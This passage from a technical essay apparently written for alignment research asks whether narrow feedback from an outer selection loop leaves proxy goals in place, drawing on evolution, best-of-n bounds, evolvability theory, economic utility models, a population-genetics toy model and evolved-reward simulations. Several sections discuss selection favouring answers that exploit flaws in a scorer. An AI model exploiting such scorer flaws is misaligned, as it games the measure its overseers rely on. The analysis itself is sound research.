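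Fitness noise lowers the limit further. Suppose that a recorded score is the candidate's true quality plus random error from a bell curve. The information that the score contains about quality is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the recorded score minus the entropy of the error alone. For a given variance V, entropy is greatest for a bell curve, where it equals ½ log2(2πeV). If quality has variance V_q and the error has variance V_e, the information per candidate is therefore at most

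$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2\pi e(V_q+V_e)\big)-\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e V_e)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{V_q}{V_e}\right).$$

When luck and quality have equal variance, the limit is ½ log2(2), or half a bit. When luck has 100 times the variance of quality, the limit is ½ log2(1.01), or about 0.007 bits.

| What the outer loop receives | Most bits per candidate | Most bits from 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
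| Best 15 of 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Full ranking | 3.6 | 108 |
| Exact score on 800 right-or-wrong questions | 9.6 | 289 |
| Score with equal variance from luck and quality | 0.5 | 15 |
| Score with 100 times more variance from luck | 0.007 | 0.2 |

In Dailey and colleagues' linear model, noise shrinks the ES update's expected movement along the gradient to 71% of its noise-free value when luck and quality have equal variance, and to 10% when luck has 100 times the variance. The sideways movement stays the same, because dividing by the standard deviation always gives the Z values the same spread.

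An experimenter can therefore narrow the channel by adding random numbers to the scores, without changing the agents, the task or the update rule. Averaging repeated tests widens it again. A hundred tests per candidate would cut the variance of the error a hundredfold and raise the limit from 0.007 to 0.5 bits.

### Choosing the best of n

Selection can also act on a model's answers instead of its weights. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a limit on how much this can change the model's behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers is at most

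$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 100, the limit is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits.

The formula can be derived by assigning each possible answer a percentile u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. A single answer sampled from the model is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winners, this comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n.

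Identifying the winner among 100 answers takes 6.6 bits, 1.4 bits more than the limit. The extra bits record that each of the 99 rejected answers is worse than the winner, and the program loses them when it discards those answers.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which other researchers had used as if it were exact, can give a value that is far too high when a model has few possible answers. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, selection can at most guarantee a 1, which is a change of one bit however many answers the model writes. The formula is close to exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice.

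The calculation also covers tournament selection, a common rule in simulated evolution, in which each parent is the fittest of n individuals drawn at random. In a large population with exact scores and no ties, the formula gives Hledík and colleagues' cost of selection C, which is the information in one choice of parent. C is 0.28 bits for tournaments of two and 5.2 bits for tournaments of 100, so an experimenter can set the selection strength in bits by choosing the tournament size.

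A limit on how much a model changes does not determine whether the change is good. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even a small change can concentrate a model's behaviour on an exploit it already produces occasionally. If one answer in 100 exploits a flaw in the scorer to earn the top score, best-of-100 sampling will return such an answer 63% of the time. With a flawless scorer, all of the same 3.62 nats of change would be toward better answers.

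### What selection can and cannot learn

Some objectives are out of reach for selection even when the scores are accurate. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out a theory of which ones in 2009. In the model of Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, an organism faces n conditions, each on or off, and must respond with yes (+1) or no (−1). An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination of conditions x, and the organism's genome encodes its actual response r. Its performance is

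$$\text{Perf}(r)=\sum_x D(x)\,f(x)\,r(x),$$

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. An organism that always responds correctly has a performance of 1, and one that is right half the time has a performance of 0.

Each generation tests a limited number of variants on a limited number of experiences, and only their overall performance influences which one survives. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can get close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n².

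Valiant proves that simple "and" rules are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose the ideal response is yes when conditions 1 and 4 are both on, but the organism responds yes whenever condition 2 is on, giving it a performance of 0. A mutation that replaces condition 2 with condition 1 raises this to 0.5, and another that adds condition 4 raises it to 1. With n conditions, only about n² mutations add, remove or swap one condition, so a moderate population can try them all.

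Parity functions are not evolvable. In a parity function, the ideal response is yes when an odd number of conditions in a hidden subset are on. An organism that uses the wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if it has only one condition wrong, so nearly correct genomes score no higher than ones that are far off. With 50 conditions, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets to search. A learner given individual experiences and their correct responses could find the subset by solving linear equations, usually with little more than 50 examples.

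*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) recounts Vitaly Feldman's 2008 proof that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner could efficiently learn it from correlational statistical queries alone. Such a query returns, with a small error, how well a proposed function agrees with the ideal one on average. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because measuring a variant's performance is itself a correlational query. To prove the converse, Feldman reduced the queries to yes-or-no questions about whether a correlation exceeds a threshold, which selection can answer by favouring or rejecting a suitable variant. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change over time.

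The theorem allows mutation to be any efficient random procedure, including one designed for the purpose, so mutations in DNA could be much less effective. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) described a large family of algorithms that use such procedures and measure performance by squared error, and took this as evidence that evolvability is more versatile than earlier examples suggested.

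Gradient descent can go further, but only if its gradients are precise enough. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), gradient descent can always do what statistical queries can, including queries about the inputs themselves. With precise enough gradients, it can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples, including one that solves for a parity function. When the gradients are coarse relative to the number of examples in each batch, it can do no more than statistical queries. Rounding the gradients is therefore another way to narrow the feedback channel. The theorem is about what some suitable network could learn, and an ordinary network may fail to learn parity even from precise gradients.

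According to the rival hypothesis, bandwidth affects only how long training takes. That is plausible for objectives like the "and" rule, where each partial correction improves the score. It can't be true of every objective, since simulated evolution would not learn a parity function in any practical number of generations. The human examples look more like the "and" rule, because an ancestor who cared a little more about calories and a little less about sweetness would presumably have done slightly better whenever the sweeter food wasn't the one with more calories.

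### When selection approximates gradient ascent

Participants in the AI safety debate have also disagreed about whether natural selection is mathematically a form of gradient ascent. The argument that it is begins with a fixed fitness function f, a genome made of continuous numbers, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. A parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant that differs by δ, and one of the two survives to reproduce. The mutant's fitness advantage is approximately δ·∇f, and its chance of survival rises with this advantage, from P₀ when there is none, at some rate c. The average change per generation is

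$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(P_0+c\,\delta\cdot\nabla f)\big]=c\,v\,\nabla f,$$

where v is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The P₀ term vanishes because mutations in opposite directions cancel. On average, then, the genome moves along the gradient.

The same reasoning applies to a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. It also applies when many mutations are spreading at once, if recombination mixes them thoroughly and none changes the effect of another.

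A critic replied that this falls well short of equivalence. Only the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another in the model, so the average step would almost have to follow the gradient, as it would in almost any local search. The average also hides how inaccurate the individual steps are. A surviving mutation is typically as nearly perpendicular to the gradient as any random mutation, and selection only makes the uphill ones more common. Even if every surviving mutation pointed uphill, a genome of a million numbers would need about 1.6 million of them before their sum had a squared cosine of one half with the gradient, and the gradient would have to stay the same throughout.

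The critic also pointed out that the randomness in mutation differs from the randomness in ordinary training, which comes from the choice of examples in each batch. If two weights' slopes always rise and fall together across examples, every batch will push both weights in a coordinated way, whereas symmetric mutations change them independently. Step sizes also follow different rules, and when mutations are not tiny, selection responds to curvature as well as slope. The argument's defender conceded that the randomness might not match but considered the step sizes minor, since popular variants of gradient descent also rescale their steps. The critic answered that engineers invent those variants because such details affect the result.

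The derivation is correct under its assumptions, and it means that selection responds to the gradient. With a fixed objective and enough small steps, low-bandwidth feedback can move an optimizer in the same average direction as high-bandwidth feedback. But the model leaves out many features of natural selection. Fitness depends on what other organisms do and changes as they evolve, populations split into species, and genes interact.

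The difference that matters most for proxy goals is the two-level structure, which Pope blames for humans diverging from fitness. Even an exact gradient of fitness with respect to the genome would leave the inner loop, in which each agent learns during its life, in place. In a simulation, an experimenter can compute such a gradient, called a meta-gradient, by differentiating through the agent's lifetime learning. Training the same agents once with meta-gradients and once with ES would change the feedback while keeping the two-level structure.

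## Models of why a narrow channel might leave proxy goals in place

Natural selection favors only traits that lead to more descendants, yet people enjoy food, sex and status for their own sake. Several economists have tried to explain this as a principal-agent problem, the standard model of an employer who cannot supervise an employee closely. Selection corresponds to the employer, the individual to the employee, and the individual's utility function to the contract. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so determines what the individual chooses. In each model, the economists look for the utility function that would leave the most descendants, which is the one selection would eventually produce.

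The models assume an outer loop with as much time and information as it needs. The proxy goals they predict come from other limits, such as limits on what an individual can observe or know, so the models do not fit well with the claim that narrow feedback from the outer objective causes proxy goals.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines an individual who chooses many times between two gambles with unknown odds. Each outcome is a rate of consumption, such as an amount of food per day, which determines a rate of reproduction. If the individual's utility reflects that rate of reproduction, a simple rule of thumb leads to the best choices without any beliefs about the odds. Robson also proves that any rule that does this well for every possible pair of gambles must choose as if it contained that utility function.

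Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that individuals value consumption instead of simply counting their offspring because nobody has enough offspring to judge by. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each option once, then commits to the more productive one and tosses a coin if they tie, will commit to A only two thirds of the time and average 1.56 offspring for each later choice. An individual born with a preference for A averages 1.67, so its descendants take over. Even ten trials of each option would leave a 6% chance of committing to B.

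Robson compares utility to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. Such a program can examine every line of play only a few moves ahead, so it needs a way to value the remaining pieces, perhaps from statistics on many complete games. Having more pieces is a proxy for winning, which is useful because the end of the game is too far ahead to search.

Delay creates the same difficulty. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that fitness plays out over more than a lifetime, so organisms have to rely on nearer goals that allow feedback and learning. Writers on AI risk have similarly argued that when the true objective gives slow feedback during training, agents that pursue a faster proxy have an advantage. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, a player has to make many correct moves in a row to find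 keys and leave a level. Programs learn the game better if they are also rewarded for curiosity, meaning for reaching sights they could not predict.

In these examples, the inner loop gets too little feedback, while the outer loop gets enough. Selection over many generations has already established that A is better than B, so more bandwidth in the outer loop would leave the preference for A in place. An agent that could observe the outer objective thousands of times in its life would need that preference much less.

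In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen criticizes Robson for neglecting other evolutionary accounts of the mind, including work on specialized mental modules and simple heuristics. If people often act on heuristics, some of the behavior that departs from maximizing fitness may come from habits rather than goals. A simulated agent's habits could also look like goals, at least until its circumstances change.

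### Rewards that make up for wrong beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, trace proxy goals to faulty beliefs. In their model, an individual accepts or rejects an option, such as some food, and survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same fixed rule. Surviving to reproduce is worth one unit of utility, and accepting is worth y units in itself. The individual accepts whenever y + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

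An individual with y = 0 cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,]=0.$$

The individual should be undecided exactly when, given its signals, the choice makes no difference on average. The proof assumes that the true average of p − q never falls as the estimate rises. It follows that y = 0 is best only if the individual judges correctly when both options look equally good to it. Errors in other cases don't matter, because they don't change what it does.

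In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual observes it perfectly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the individual's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of y, the taste for eating, is 1/3. An individual that cares only about success succeeds 50.0% of the time, and one with the added taste succeeds 52.5% of the time. One with correct beliefs and no added taste would succeed 55.6% of the time. The taste therefore makes up for less than half of the success lost to bad beliefs, but selection still favours it.

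Suppose the individual's descendants discover that q is 1/3 but keep the taste. They now accept whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is always, so their success rate falls back to 50.0%. The proxy that corrected a mistake now causes one of the same size, only because the descendants learned something true. This is proxy-goal divergence without any new technology or unfamiliar environment.

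The argument depends heavily on the assumption that selection cannot correct the beliefs directly. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it with the example of carrots. Random mutations will easily make some people like carrots a little more than others, and selection can keep whichever degree of liking works best. Evolving a brain that is born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on health would also take trial and error, but in a space with vastly more dimensions. An individual also could not learn how particular nutrients affect births in time to use the knowledge.

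The bandwidth of the outer loop could matter in this economic model because a taste is one number, which even a narrow channel can adjust, whereas an accurate picture of the world requires many. An outer loop with more bandwidth might instill that picture and make the taste unnecessary. The model doesn't show that it would, because it assumes a fixed rule for interpreting signals, regardless of bandwidth. A simulation could test this by letting both the rule and the taste evolve, and checking whether a narrow channel produces the taste instead of an accurate picture.

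The model also predicts a larger built-in reward when the individual's estimates are less reliable. If p − q averages a + bδ, with a and b positive, the best reward is y = a/b. A small b means that the estimates are only weakly related to the truth, so the reward has to be strong enough to override them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

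Errors also differ between situations. A hunter may have good information about the danger of today's hunt but poor information about the risk of famine, so the best reward for eating meat already at hand differs from the best reward for hunting it. If selection cannot attach a separate reward to each action, it can do better by making the individual feel worse when tempting food goes uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are hard to resist on the table but easy to leave in the pantry. Measuring an agent's goals from one choice in one setting may therefore poorly predict what it will do in another.

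### When offspring alone could be the goal

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) distinguish lasting facts, such as the value of fatty food, from local facts, such as where today's food is. Lasting facts have shaped selection for a very long time, while only the individual knows the local ones. At one extreme, an individual who also knew the lasting facts would make the best choices if it desired only offspring. The other extreme is an automaton whose reward depends on every local fact and goes only to the best action in each circumstance. Rayo and Robson consider both extremes unrealistic for humans.

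Between these extremes, they prove that a utility function of the form

$$U = y + \alpha(x,s)$$

leads the individual to the best possible choice. Here y is the number of offspring, x is the individual's action, s stands for the lasting facts, and α is a reward for the action itself. The proof makes some assumptions about how actions combine, for example that doing more of one never makes another less useful. Their illustration of α is smell. People aren't born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children, but mates with compatible immune systems tend to smell good.

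Offspring remain in this utility function, so the model predicts an individual with a mixture of goals that still includes the outer objective. That seems closer to how people behave than a pure proxy would be, since many people want children. The limiting factor in this model is what the individual knows. As in the carrot example, the proxy works only while the individual is ignorant of the facts behind it.

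### A reward with limited resolution

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005), a draft of an article published in 2007, describes a different limit. It models happiness as a measuring instrument with two faults. The instrument's range is fixed, say from 0 to 1, because a brain can produce only so much reward. Its resolution is also limited, so an individual cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount ε.

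Suppose an individual is choosing between two places to gather fruit. One yields 50 pieces on average and the other 52, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, the expected happiness at the two places differs by only 0.02. If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 51 pieces, the difference is about 0.08, because the better place is that much more likely to yield at least 51. An individual with ε = 0.05 could choose correctly with the second function but not with the first.

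Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best function when luck follows a bell curve or a similar distribution. However, it works only near the jump. If the same individual moved to a richer valley with averages of 90 and 92, both places would make it happy nearly every time, so it would stop caring which was better. The jump therefore has to move as circumstances change. In the model, it follows what the individual can expect to achieve, judging by past results and by how well others are doing. *Adaptive Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) proposes a simple mechanism that makes such adjustments during an individual's life.

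The resulting individual wants to beat a benchmark, although selection favours as much output as possible. Output here already stands for things like health, wealth and sex, so the model doesn't explain why people value those instead of offspring. It does show that low resolution inside the agent can change the shape of a goal, because without the limit ε, every happiness function that rises with output would lead to the same choices.

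### Proxies that save thought or space

Alignment researchers have suggested that an outer loop might also settle on proxies because they save the learner computation. As the stubbed toe example showed, a learner with a proxy does not have to work out what serves the objective. The outer loop has done part of that calculation in advance, and the learner can use the time saved to make better plans. The benefit should be greater in complicated environments, which also contain more things that could serve as proxies, and greater still if the learner is penalized for computing time. Such a penalty could therefore encourage proxy goals even when the outer loop can measure the objective perfectly.

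Simplicity may also keep proxy goals in place. There are many possible proxies and only one true objective, so the simplest goal that does well in training will probably be a proxy. In evolution, the limited size of the genome adds to the pressure toward simple goals, and a wider feedback channel would not relieve it.

Sophisticated learners might be an exception. Once an agent understands the criteria the outer loop uses to select agents, wanting to meet those criteria may be the most effective motive it could have. The stubbed-toe argument is weaker for an agent that can instantly see how a stubbed toe affects its fitness.

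### A toy model of the true goal and the proxy

None of these models specifies how wide the feedback channel must be for selection to replace a proxy with the true goal. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how the required width depends on population size.

Suppose that every agent in a population of N has a proxy goal, and that one mutant is born with the true goal. The two goals lead to the same action except in a fraction e of training cases, where the proxy costs an agent a fraction c of its fitness. The mutant's selection coefficient is then s = ce. With c = 0.1 and e = 0.01, for example, s is 0.001. Kimura's formula for the chance that the mutant's descendants eventually replace everyone else is

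$$P=\frac{1-\exp(-2s)}{1-\exp(-2Ns)}.$$

If s were zero, the chance would be 1/N, because every agent would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population. With s = 0.001, a mutant in a population of 100 succeeds 1.10% of the time, barely more than the neutral 1%. In a population of 10,000, it succeeds 0.20% of the time, which is 20 times the neutral 0.01%. Each mutant is less likely to succeed in the larger population, but that population produces 100 times as many mutants.

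Mutations can also turn the true goal back into the proxy. Suppose these mutations are as common as the reverse ones, and that mutations are rare enough for each to spread or die out before the next arises. Applying the formula in both directions shows that, over a long period, the population spends exp(2(N − 1)s) times as long with the true goal as with the proxy.

| Population N | Ns | Success of one true-goal mutant | Compared with neutral chance | Share of time with the proxy |
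|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.10% | 1.1 times | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.23% | 2.3 times | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 20 times | About 2 billionths |

Bandwidth makes the most difference near Ns = 1. Far below that point, which goal evolves is close to random, and far above it, almost no proxy goals remain for extra bandwidth to correct. If one birth in 100,000 switches goals, a population of 10,000 will take about 5,000 generations on average to produce a successful true-goal mutant, and a population of 100 will take about 91,000. But the smaller population will also repeatedly lose the true goal, so running the simulation for longer will not bring the proxy's share below 45%. This contradicts the rival hypothesis that bandwidth affects only how long training takes.

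If the training cases never separate the two goals, then e = 0 and s = 0, so the true goal has no advantage in a population of any size. When e is above zero, it matters as much as N, because the two enter Ns only as a product. An experimenter who cannot run ten times as many agents could get nearly the same effect by making conflicts between the goals ten times as common.

Random error in the scores also weakens selection against the proxy. If parents are chosen by score rank, random error with 100 times the variance of quality cuts s to about a tenth. In a population of 10,000, this lowers Ns from 10 to 1 and raises the proxy's share from 2 billionths to 12%.

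### How far the toy model holds

Mutations toward a proxy and mutations toward the true goal probably aren't equally common. If there are many proxies, or if proxies are simpler than the true goal, mutations toward a proxy could be, say, 1,000 times as common. A population of 1,000 would then have a proxy 99% of the time instead of 12%. Selection can overcome this bias in a larger population, because its effect grows exponentially with N while the bias stays fixed. The two balance when 2(N − 1)s equals the natural logarithm of 1,000, which here means a population of about 3,500. With e = 0, selection doesn't counter the bias at any population size, and the population has a proxy 99.9% of the time.

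A goal may also change gradually rather than in one mutation. Suppose 100 genes each contribute a hundredth of the difference, and recombination lets them evolve independently. Each gene then has s = 0.00001, so even in a population of 10,000, about 45% of the genes will favour the proxy at any time. The agents would have mixed goals, and removing the mixture would require a bigger population than the table implies.

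The most doubtful assumption is that an agent with the true goal is otherwise just as competent. All the economic models deny this. An agent that pursues the outer objective directly may learn from too few examples, act on mistaken beliefs or spend too long thinking. If this costs it a fraction k of its fitness, then roughly

$$s=ce-k.$$

When k is larger than ce, the proxy has the advantage, and a wider channel will entrench it. In Samuelson and Swinkels' example, the taste for eating raises the success rate from 50.0% to 52.5%, a relative advantage of about 5%. With that advantage, under the toy model, even a population of 100 would have the pure goal less than 0.01% of the time. The pure goal would appear more often in a tiny population, where drift outweighs selection.

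This reverses the claim about bandwidth without changing the mathematics. Human evolution could have produced proxies because selection was too weak to remove them, or because it was strong enough to create them. The usual examples don't distinguish these explanations. A liking for sweetness looks more like a good solution for an animal that could not measure calories than an error that selection never corrected, but it could be either. An experimenter could test which explanation applies in a simulation by giving some agents direct and frequent information about the outer objective, which should lower k, and seeing whether more bandwidth then reduces divergence.

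### Weak selection and flawed scores

So far, the outer objective has been correct. If the score has a flaw, weak selection can be an advantage, because it may also fail to find behaviour that exploits the flaw. An exploit that raises the score is another mutant with a positive s. With s = 0.001, a population of 100 would have the exploit 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and a population of 10,000 would have it almost always.

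Wahi shows that less optimization does not always mean less exposure to such flaws. Wahi uses "proxy" to mean the score itself, not a goal inside the learner. If the score's error on any answer lies within a range of width M, changing a model's behaviour by d nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence can change the score's average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-100 sampling, d can reach 3.62 nats. The limit then exceeds M, which is already the most the average error could change.

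Wahi also gives a counterexample to ranking methods by how far they can move a model. A model starts equally likely to give any of three worthless answers, but a flawed score gives the second answer one point. One method can raise the first answer's probability to 0.7, a change of 0.280 nats. Another can only raise the second answer's probability to 0.4, a change of 0.013 nats. The first method can change the model more, but it moves the model away from the answer the score overrates. The score therefore overrates the model by at most 0.33 with the first method, compared with 0.40 with the second.

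Wahi's larger example has five possible answers, with true values from 0 to 0.9, and two flawed scores. The first score ranks highest a poor answer that the model produces only once in 200 attempts. The second ranks highest a worthless answer that the model produces half the time. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31. Under the first score, Wahi's formula for best-of-n sampling gives an average of 0.68 when the highest-scoring of eight answers is chosen, but only 0.29 when it is chosen from 100, so limiting selection prevents most of the harm. Under the second score, choosing from just eight answers lowers the average to about 0.003.

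Narrow feedback therefore protects against exploits that are initially rare, but does little to prevent common ones. An experimenter who accidentally used a flawed fitness function might find that low bandwidth improved the agents' behaviour and conclude that it had improved their goals. However, selection may just have been too weak for the agents to evolve a way to exploit the flaw.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

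One critic of the evolution argument rejects its premise that selection optimized humans for genetic fitness. In this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. Selection once favoured light peppered moths over dark ones because birds caught the dark ones more easily. It favoured dark moths after soot blackened English cities, and light ones again when the air cleared. In each period, the favoured colour had the higher fitness by definition. A breeder who likes pale moths could calculate the fitness of the genes for paleness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness.

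The critic concludes that humans never had a single goal to lose. Selection favoured many desires, including a desire to care for children, and people still have them. Foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, so weighing children against other things is not new. An AI system trained consistently toward one goal might therefore keep it more reliably than humans kept theirs.

A defender of the analogy replied that selection did not pick the moths' colours at random. A breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas in the wild, survival and reproduction determine which colour spreads. Tactics also commonly change in AI training. A program learning Go may benefit from a trick until its opponents learn to answer it, but the objective is still to win. Another commenter added that selection always favours the conditional trait "long fur in the cold,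 short fur in the heat". Animals lack a complete set of such rules because the rules would be too complex to maintain, not because selection had a different objective.

The critic accepted the weaker claim that a drive persists after its consequences have changed, but rejected the stronger claim that people now behave in ways unrelated to what selection favoured. The weaker claim is enough to justify an experiment on proxy goals, which can then measure how far behaviour diverges from what selection favours. Simulated agents are easier to judge than humans because the experimenter writes the fitness function and can hold it constant.

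Environmental changes like those the moths faced could even favor the true goal. An agent that always prefers dark surroundings will do badly whenever the soot clears, while one that prefers whatever hides it will do well with or without soot. In the toy model, this means a larger e. A simulation with a fixed objective but a changing environment would expose more of its proxies to selection and need less bandwidth to remove them.

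## Simulations that evolve agents able to learn

Since the 1980s, researchers have run simulations in which an outer loop shapes agents that also learn during their lives (the inner loop). In some of these, the outer loop sets the agent's reward, the internal signal that determines which behaviour the inner loop strengthens. The researchers mostly wanted to know how learning affects evolution or where curiosity comes from, but their results also bear on whether proxy goals appear when the outer loop has plenty of feedback.

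### How learning changes what selection can detect

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes an early simulation of this kind, which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built in 1987. Each agent was a network with 20 possible connections, and only one combination of present and absent connections worked. Each gene fixed one connection as present or absent, or left it open. The agent had 1,000 random guesses at the open connections, and it scored higher the sooner it found the working combination.

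An agent whose genome sets 10 connections correctly and leaves 10 open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the open ones right on each guess, so it succeeds within 1,000 guesses 62% of the time. With 9 correct and 11 open, it succeeds 39% of the time. Selection can therefore favour a single additional correct gene. Without learning, all but one of the 1,048,576 possible networks would get the same lowest score. Evolution found networks with every connection correctly fixed when agents could learn, and never found one when they couldn't.

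Learning helps animals survive until evolution makes the learned behaviour innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Learning also affects feedback bandwidth. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the score almost never distinguished one genome from another without learning but often did with it, even though the population and selection rule were the same. An experimenter who compares two kinds of learner may therefore accidentally change the bandwidth of the outer loop.

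These agents could not evolve a wrong goal, because the program told them when they had found the answer.

### Goals that evolved alongside instincts

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let the goals evolve too. In Mitchell and Forrest's account, agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two neural networks, and its genome set the initial weights of both. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation. Its weights stayed fixed for life, so the agent inherited its goals. The action network chose the next move. Its initial weights acted as instincts, and learning changed them so that the agent repeated moves that raised its rating.

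No program scored these agents. They reproduced if they gathered enough energy and died if they starved or a predator caught them. Ackley told Kevin Kelly, for the book *Out of Control*, that death was the "dumbest, least informative teacher" he had been looking for.

Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that learned without evolving lasted almost as long, and those that evolved without learning died out much sooner. In the early generations, the genes that made food attractive varied little between agents, which suggests that selection was preserving them. Later, these genes varied more, while the genes for the action network's starting weights became more uniform. Ackley and Littman concluded that agents had begun to approach food by instinct and no longer needed to learn to do so.

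If they were right, selection stopped maintaining a goal even though food still mattered just as much. Selection can act on a goal only through behaviour, and instinct now produced the behaviour. In the previous section's toy model, a mutation in the goal would then have a selection coefficient near zero. Such a population could keep behaving well while its goals drifted, and its members might then learn the wrong things where their instincts failed. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

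The original experiment is also hard to repeat. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world because the original publication included no code, learning rates or statistical tests. It ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each kind of agent. Populations that evolved and learned lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone and 864 for agents that moved at random. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules added about 200 steps, so the design of the learner mattered more than whether it evolved.

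This confirms the original ranking but doesn't show whether the goals changed. According to *Out of Control*, successful agents in Ackley and Littman's world lived for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times as long as an entire trial in the new version. Survival time is also a poor measure of goals, because agents that learned but inherited nothing lasted nearly as long, even though selection had never shaped their goals.

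A world without a fitness function also has no clear objective for agents' goals to diverge from. Ackley edited the genes of some evolved agents so that they could use resources they had been ignoring. The edited agents did better individually, but their populations were smaller and always close to extinction. An experimenter could judge success by individuals or by populations, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether a given goal was good.

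### Measuring how closely rewards follow fitness

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, avoided this problem by specifying the fitness value of every state. Their worlds had four actions and 16 states, each worth −1, 0 or +1. Agents saw the number of the current state but never its value. As in Ackley and Littman's world, an inherited network produced a reward and a second network learned from it. Each population had 60 agents, which became parents with probability proportional to fitness. Batali and Grundy ran every setting ten times.

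They then measured the correlation between reward and fitness across the 16 states. In the world where learning helped most, the correlation reached about 0.6 by generation 50 and just over 0.7 by generation 200. In the other two worlds, it levelled off near 0.25 and 0.4. Giving the agents five times as long to learn did not raise the correlation.

A correlation of 0.7 is better than it looks, because the learning rule depended only on whether the reward was above 0.5. In that world, four states were worth +1, four were worth −1 and eight were worth 0. A yes-or-no reward that picked out exactly the four best states would have a correlation of 0.82 with fitness. Finer distinctions in the reward would not have affected what the agents learned, so even an outer loop with unlimited bandwidth could not have selected for them.

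Instincts also made the rewards less accurate. Batali and Grundy tested a second kind of agent, which learned to predict the reward that each action would bring. In two of the three worlds, the correlation between rewards and fitness barely rose above zero. The researchers then gave the learning network random starting weights in every generation, so that agents could not inherit instincts. The agents performed much worse, but their rewards followed fitness more closely. This supports Ackley and Littman's explanation that selection stops maintaining goals once instincts produce the behavior those goals used to teach.

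Batali and Grundy found that some of the remaining inaccuracy was useful, because the evolved rewards were distorted in ways that often made good behaviour easier to learn. But they used only one population size and one selection rule, so we cannot tell from their results which distortions selection favoured and which were errors it was too weak to remove.

### Testing every reward on a list

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, largely removed this ambiguity by replacing evolution with an exhaustive search. They listed thousands of reward functions, gave each one to learning agents and recorded the fitness that the agents accumulated. The best reward function is

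$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\mid r,E}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where E is a randomly chosen environment, h is the life history of an agent that learns there from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The agent tries to maximize r and never sees F.

In the first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal earned one unit of fitness. Drinking earned none, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned at random. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step, or −0.05 if it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty had to be the right size, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst kept it down but ate too seldom.

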